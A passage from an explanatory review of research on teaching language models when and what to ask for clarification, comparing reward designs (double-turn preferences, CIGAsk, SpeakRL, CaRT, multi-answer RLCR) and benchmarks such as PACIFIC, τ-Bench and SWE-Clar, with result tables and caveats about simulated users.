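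*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person who supervises several tasks at once. Answering a question about one task takes attention that another may need, so an agent may do better to search for the missing information itself. It can also do other work while it waits for a reply. People may follow a similar rule with each other. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when their best available action risks a substantial loss compared with what they could achieve with full information.

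### Double-turn preferences

Annotators who compare single replies don't see what a clarifying question leads to. In their 2024 paper on modelling future conversation turns, Zhang and colleagues compared replies by the answers that users eventually received. They call the resulting judgements double-turn preferences, and produce them as follows:

1. Take a question with several listed answers, and simulate one user for each answer.
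2. Have the model write six candidate clarifying questions. If it is also learning when to ask, add one direct answer.
3. For each user, have a simulator read the clarifying question and the answer that user wants, then write a reply.
4. Have a model answer each user in the light of that reply.
5. Score each candidate by the share of users who get the answer they wanted. Score the direct answer against the same users.
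6. Rank the candidates, favouring the direct answer in a tie, and train the model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

For *MasterChef Junior*, answering with the American date satisfies one of two simulated users and scores 0.5. Asking which country the user means scores 1, so asking wins. If a question has only one reading and the model knows the answer, both responses score 1 and the direct answer wins the tie. The direct answer also wins if the model doesn't know the British date, because asking then also scores 0.5. The tie-break acts as a tiny penalty for asking, since a clarifying question wins if it satisfies even one more user than the direct answer does.

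The table shows how closely the final answers matched the listed ones, as an F1 score from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by a reward model for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

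Double-turn preferences beat the reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points, which the paper summarises as 4% to 5%. The models that could choose whether to ask for clarification did so on 56% to 61% of the questions and lost much of the gain from always asking.

The paper also reports a 3% improvement over existing methods in deciding when to ask. Its measure counts a direct answer as the right choice only if the question is clear and the model's answer is correct. By this measure, Llama 2 chose correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for asking at random equally often. Its choices matched annotators' ambiguity labels only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. A separate classifier matched the labels better, at 59.0%, but led to slightly worse answers. These results are consistent with the model having learned to ask when a reply would help it, which isn't always when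 annotators see an ambiguity.

The simulated users may have made clarifying questions look more useful than they are. Compared with answering directly, always asking raised F1 by 11.7 to 14.6 points on questions that annotators had labelled clear, about as much as on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. But GPT-4 played the users, and it had the answer each user wanted and could hint at it. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer but kept those that only narrowed it down. Someone who asks a factual question usually can't give such hints.

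Even the advantage over the reward model was larger on clear questions (6.7 to 7.3 points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5.0). Training may therefore have partly taught the models to ask questions that draw out hints.

### CIGAsk: separate rewards for when and what to ask

CIGAsk, a reinforcement-learning method that Li and colleagues released in September 2026, gives its simulated user the intended question instead of the answer. Its reward has three parts:

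reward = F1 of the final answer + 0.3 × information gain of each clarifying question + bonus for the decision to ask

The information gain measures how much the user's reply helps to predict the right answer:

information gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without the reply)

If the right answer has a probability of 20% without the reply and 80% with it, the gain is log(4), or 1.39, which adds 0.42 to the reward. This gain differs from the information gain in Kim and colleagues' method, which depends on how predictable a question's wording is.

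In one example, a user asked for the "operating loss carryforward amount" in a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. A model guided only by a prompt asked for more context, and the user repeated the request. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

The bonus depends on whether annotators labeled the query ambiguous or clear. If the query is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking a clarifying question and loses 0.3 for answering directly. If the query is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets no bonus for answering directly.

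Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to simulate the user. Their main dataset, PACIFIC, contains questions about financial tables, and 16% of the questions are ambiguous. The table shows the larger model's results on PACIFIC.

| Version | F1 of answers | Asked on ambiguous queries | Asked on clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
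| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk without the information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without either | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus mostly determines how often the model asks, and the information gain makes its questions more useful. But the model also asks on 26% of clear queries, so if 16% of the test queries are ambiguous, about 61% of its questions are about clear queries.

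The model also asked for clarification on 9.4% of questions from NQ-Open, a dataset outside its training. It probably missed most of the ambiguities there, because AmbigQA's annotators found more than half of the NQ-Open questions they checked to be ambiguous. Li and colleagues, however, present the low rate as restraint. When they trained a model on AmbigQA's questions, the share of exactly right answers reached 51.1%, up from 10.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

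A frozen copy of the model calculates the information gain. When Li and colleagues instead had the model score its own questions during training, F1 on PACIFIC fell to 0.607, and it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries. They attribute this to the scores shifting as the model changes. All their results come from a single training run per version, with a simulated user who always cooperates.

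### A separate clarifier for agents

The CIGAsk bonus requires someone to label each training query as clear or ambiguous. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, avoid this by rewarding only the change in how well a model can predict the user's goal:

reward = average log probability of the goal's tokens after the exchange − the same average before it

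The model earns a reward of 0 if it doesn't ask a question. A question that brings in irrelevant text tends to earn a negative reward because it makes the user's goal harder to predict. The reward therefore teaches the model both when and what to ask, but researchers need to know each user's true goal to calculate it.

One clarifier is a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained to work alongside an agent. After the agent uses a tool, the clarifier reads the history and either asks the user a question or does nothing. Its training data came from 500 retail tasks in τ-Bench, a test of agents that use tools to fulfil users' requests. The simulated user revealed information only in response to specific, relevant questions, so that the clarifier could not earn a reward by asking vague ones.

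The table gives success rates, averaged over five agents, on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The clarifier was not trained on airline tasks.

| Clarifier | Retail | Airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 24.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B, without this training | 21.9% | 24.0% | 2.6 |
| Trained 1.7B model | 24.2% | 29.9% | 1.2 |

Deng and colleagues report a modest average gain of 3.7 percentage points, though their figures for the individual agents average 3.4. The larger gain, on airline tasks, amounts to fewer than three extra successes per agent.

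This is partly because the agents often failed for other reasons. The weakest agents gained little from any clarifier, and an agent based on Qwen3 8B succeeded only 18% of the time even with the user's full intent in the prompt. As the researchers raised the maximum number of questions, average success rose from about 15% to more than 21%, then levelled off or fell.

They also tried replacing the reward with another model's rating of each question's quality. With the Qwen3 8B agent, this matched the information reward on retail tasks (18.3% success) but lowered success on airline tasks to 8.0%, from 14.3% without a clarifier. Apparently, a well-written question doesn't always get the agent the information it needs.

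### SpeakRL: rewarding well-formed questions

Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, relied on such ratings and got a much larger gain. The model writes its private reasoning and its clarifying question between separate markers, and its reward is

reward = score for the correct format + a judge's score for the question

Another model judges whether the question is relevant, clear and specific, and whether it moves the task forward. Training does not reward completing the task.

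The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to write about 25,000 ambiguous dialogues, starting from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about booking hotels, restaurants and trains. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it with a simulated user.

| Method | Successful tasks | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 25.6% | 8.12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.8% | 7.32 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5.92 |
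| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no extra training | 44.1% | 6.28 |

SpeakRL's lead over DPO is smaller than the variation in the results. For DPO, the researchers paired successful conversations that included clarifying questions with failed ones that had the same goal but no such questions. Training on these pairs produced nearly all of SpeakRL's gain, while imitating only the successful conversations helped little.

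The reward does less to teach a model when not to ask. A response earns the full format score only if it contains a clarifying question, and Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they don't penalise needless ones. Conversations became shorter in the tests, so the model didn't start asking endless questions. But the training and test tasks came from the same source, and Claude Sonnet 4 played the user and, in the main setup, judged the questions. The airline results in Deng and colleagues' study give reason to doubt that the gain would carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

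### CaRT: when to stop asking

Some tasks need a series of questions, and the model has to recognise when it knows enough to stop asking. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make only this decision. Their main test was medical diagnosis, where a model playing a doctor questions a simulated patient.

To prepare the training data, the researchers measured how often Llama 3.1 8B reached the right diagnosis after each question and reply. When an exchange raised the success rate by at least 50%, they labelled the conversation through that exchange "terminate". They then made a second version, labelled "continue", by replacing the last exchange with one that left the success rate below 30%. The two versions differ only in that exchange, so a model can't tell them apart by length. GPT-4o wrote a reason for each label, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on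 the reasons and labels.

Ordinary fine-tuning on stopping points taught the model to stop once a conversation got long, whatever the patient had said. The CaRT model was more likely to stop just after a decisive reply. Its choice of when to stop also led to more correct diagnoses than always asking its average number of questions. This advantage was smaller but still present on skin diseases, which the training hadn't covered. There, the untrained model and the one with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than with a fixed number of questions.

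The paired conversations contributed more than the written reasons. On a test of whether a conversation contained enough information, the untrained model was right 56.7% of the time. Training on the pairs alone raised this to 84.9%, but adding the reasons lowered it to 66.3%. Liu and colleagues argue that the reasons still help, because they make decisions steadier over a conversation and produce internal representations that generalise better. Further reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, tended to make conversations longer.

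### A test with real users

All the trained models described so far were tested with simulated users. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, also tested theirs with people. They worked on image generation, where a request nearly always leaves something out. For example, someone who asks for a picture of a family at breakfast may care more about the wood of the table than the food if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

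The researchers started from very detailed image descriptions, split each into separate details, hid some of them, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description for the image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered:

reward = importance of the recovered details ÷ importance of all hidden details

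If four equally important details were missing and the model recovered three, it scored 0.75. Some simulated users ran out of patience without warning, so the model did better if it asked the most useful questions first.

They trained Qwen3-8B this way and compared it with the original model in 456 sessions with 76 participants, who wrote their own requests and tried to match a reference image. With the trained model, participants' images matched the reference significantly better, and they needed significantly fewer questions and less time. This is the best evidence that what a model learns from simulated users can carry over to real ones. But these participants had an image to match, and people with only a vague idea of what they want may find the same questions harder to answer.

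### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Silent assumptions do more harm in programming, because later code may depend on them before anyone notices the mistake. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking helps current models, using 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client without limit. It then had to write the software without further contact, and passed only if the result met every acceptance test.

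GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of tasks, the most of the nine models, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63%. For two other models, the researchers varied how much the agent could find out.

| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, questions to the client | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

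Asking the client questions closed 62% of the gap between scores with no contact and scores with complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The very low scores without contact probably exaggerate the harm of guessing in ordinary work, because the tests required particular ways of starting the program and particular input and output formats, some of which an agent could learn only from the client. The instructions also told agents to clarify these details, so the results show how much asking helps, not whether the agents would have asked without being told.

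The agents sometimes misunderstood the client's replies. After the conversation, a separate copy of each agent answered questions about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the copy answered wrongly on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Even when the agents described a requirement correctly, their software sometimes failed to meet it.

According to *CONTRA* (2026), coding agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, while ClarifyGPT, which looks for disagreements between several programs written for the same request, asks many unnecessary ones. *CONTRA* has a model write programs for the different possible answers to a question, then runs them to see whether they behave differently. If they all behave the same way, the agent has no reason to ask. This lets a computer check the ask-or-answer rule, although it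 tests only whether the answer matters and not by how much. With four coding agents, the method balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than the methods it was compared with.

### Answering several readings at once

When a question has only a few readings with short answers, a model can answer all of them instead of guessing or asking. Zhang and colleagues let their direct-answer models give as many answers as the dataset listed, chosen from the most frequent of 20 samples. On ambiguous questions, these models had F1 scores of 17 to 20, compared with 28 to 32 for models that always asked. This isn't a fair test of a well-organised answer, because the direct-answer models weren't trained to cover different readings and the simulated users may have given hints to the models that asked.

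Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to give several answers in one response, each with a probability. They extended RLCR, which rewards a single right answer and honest confidence in it:

reward = number of right answers − average of (confidence − correctness)²

Here correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model gives the American date with 60% confidence and the British date with 40%, and a grader accepts only the date each user wants. One of the two answers is always right, so correctness is 1. The average penalty is 0.24, which leaves an expected reward of 0.76. Under ordinary RLCR, giving only the American date, with 60% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.36.

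The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at a time. In one dataset, DDXPlus, the task is to give a patient's plausible diagnoses from a brief description.

| Training and prompt | Correct diagnoses per set of three | First answer right | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR for one answer, sampled three times | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
| RLCR for one answer, prompted for three | 0.49 | 32% | 703 |
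| RLCR for several answers | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |

The model trained with the new method found more of the correct diagnoses and wrote far less text. But its first answer was right less often, which matters to users who read only that one. Prompting the older model for three answers worked badly.

Calibration was uneven. The first answer had an ECE of 0.01 on DDXPlus, but 0.31 on HotpotQA questions with some of the relevant text removed, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. The model tended to make its three probabilities add up to 100%, which left no room for all three answers being wrong, although the right answer was among them only 27% of the time.

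The uncertainty in these diagnosis and HotpotQA tests comes from missing information, not from questions with several meanings. The reward also doesn't require the model to explain why its answers differ. If a question could refer to an American or a British programme, giving both dates with probabilities of 60% and 40% helps only if the response says which programme each date belongs to. Once it does, the user no longer needs the percentages. Some tasks also allow only one answer. An agent that has to book one flight can't act on two readings of the request, so it still has to ask which is meant or choose one.
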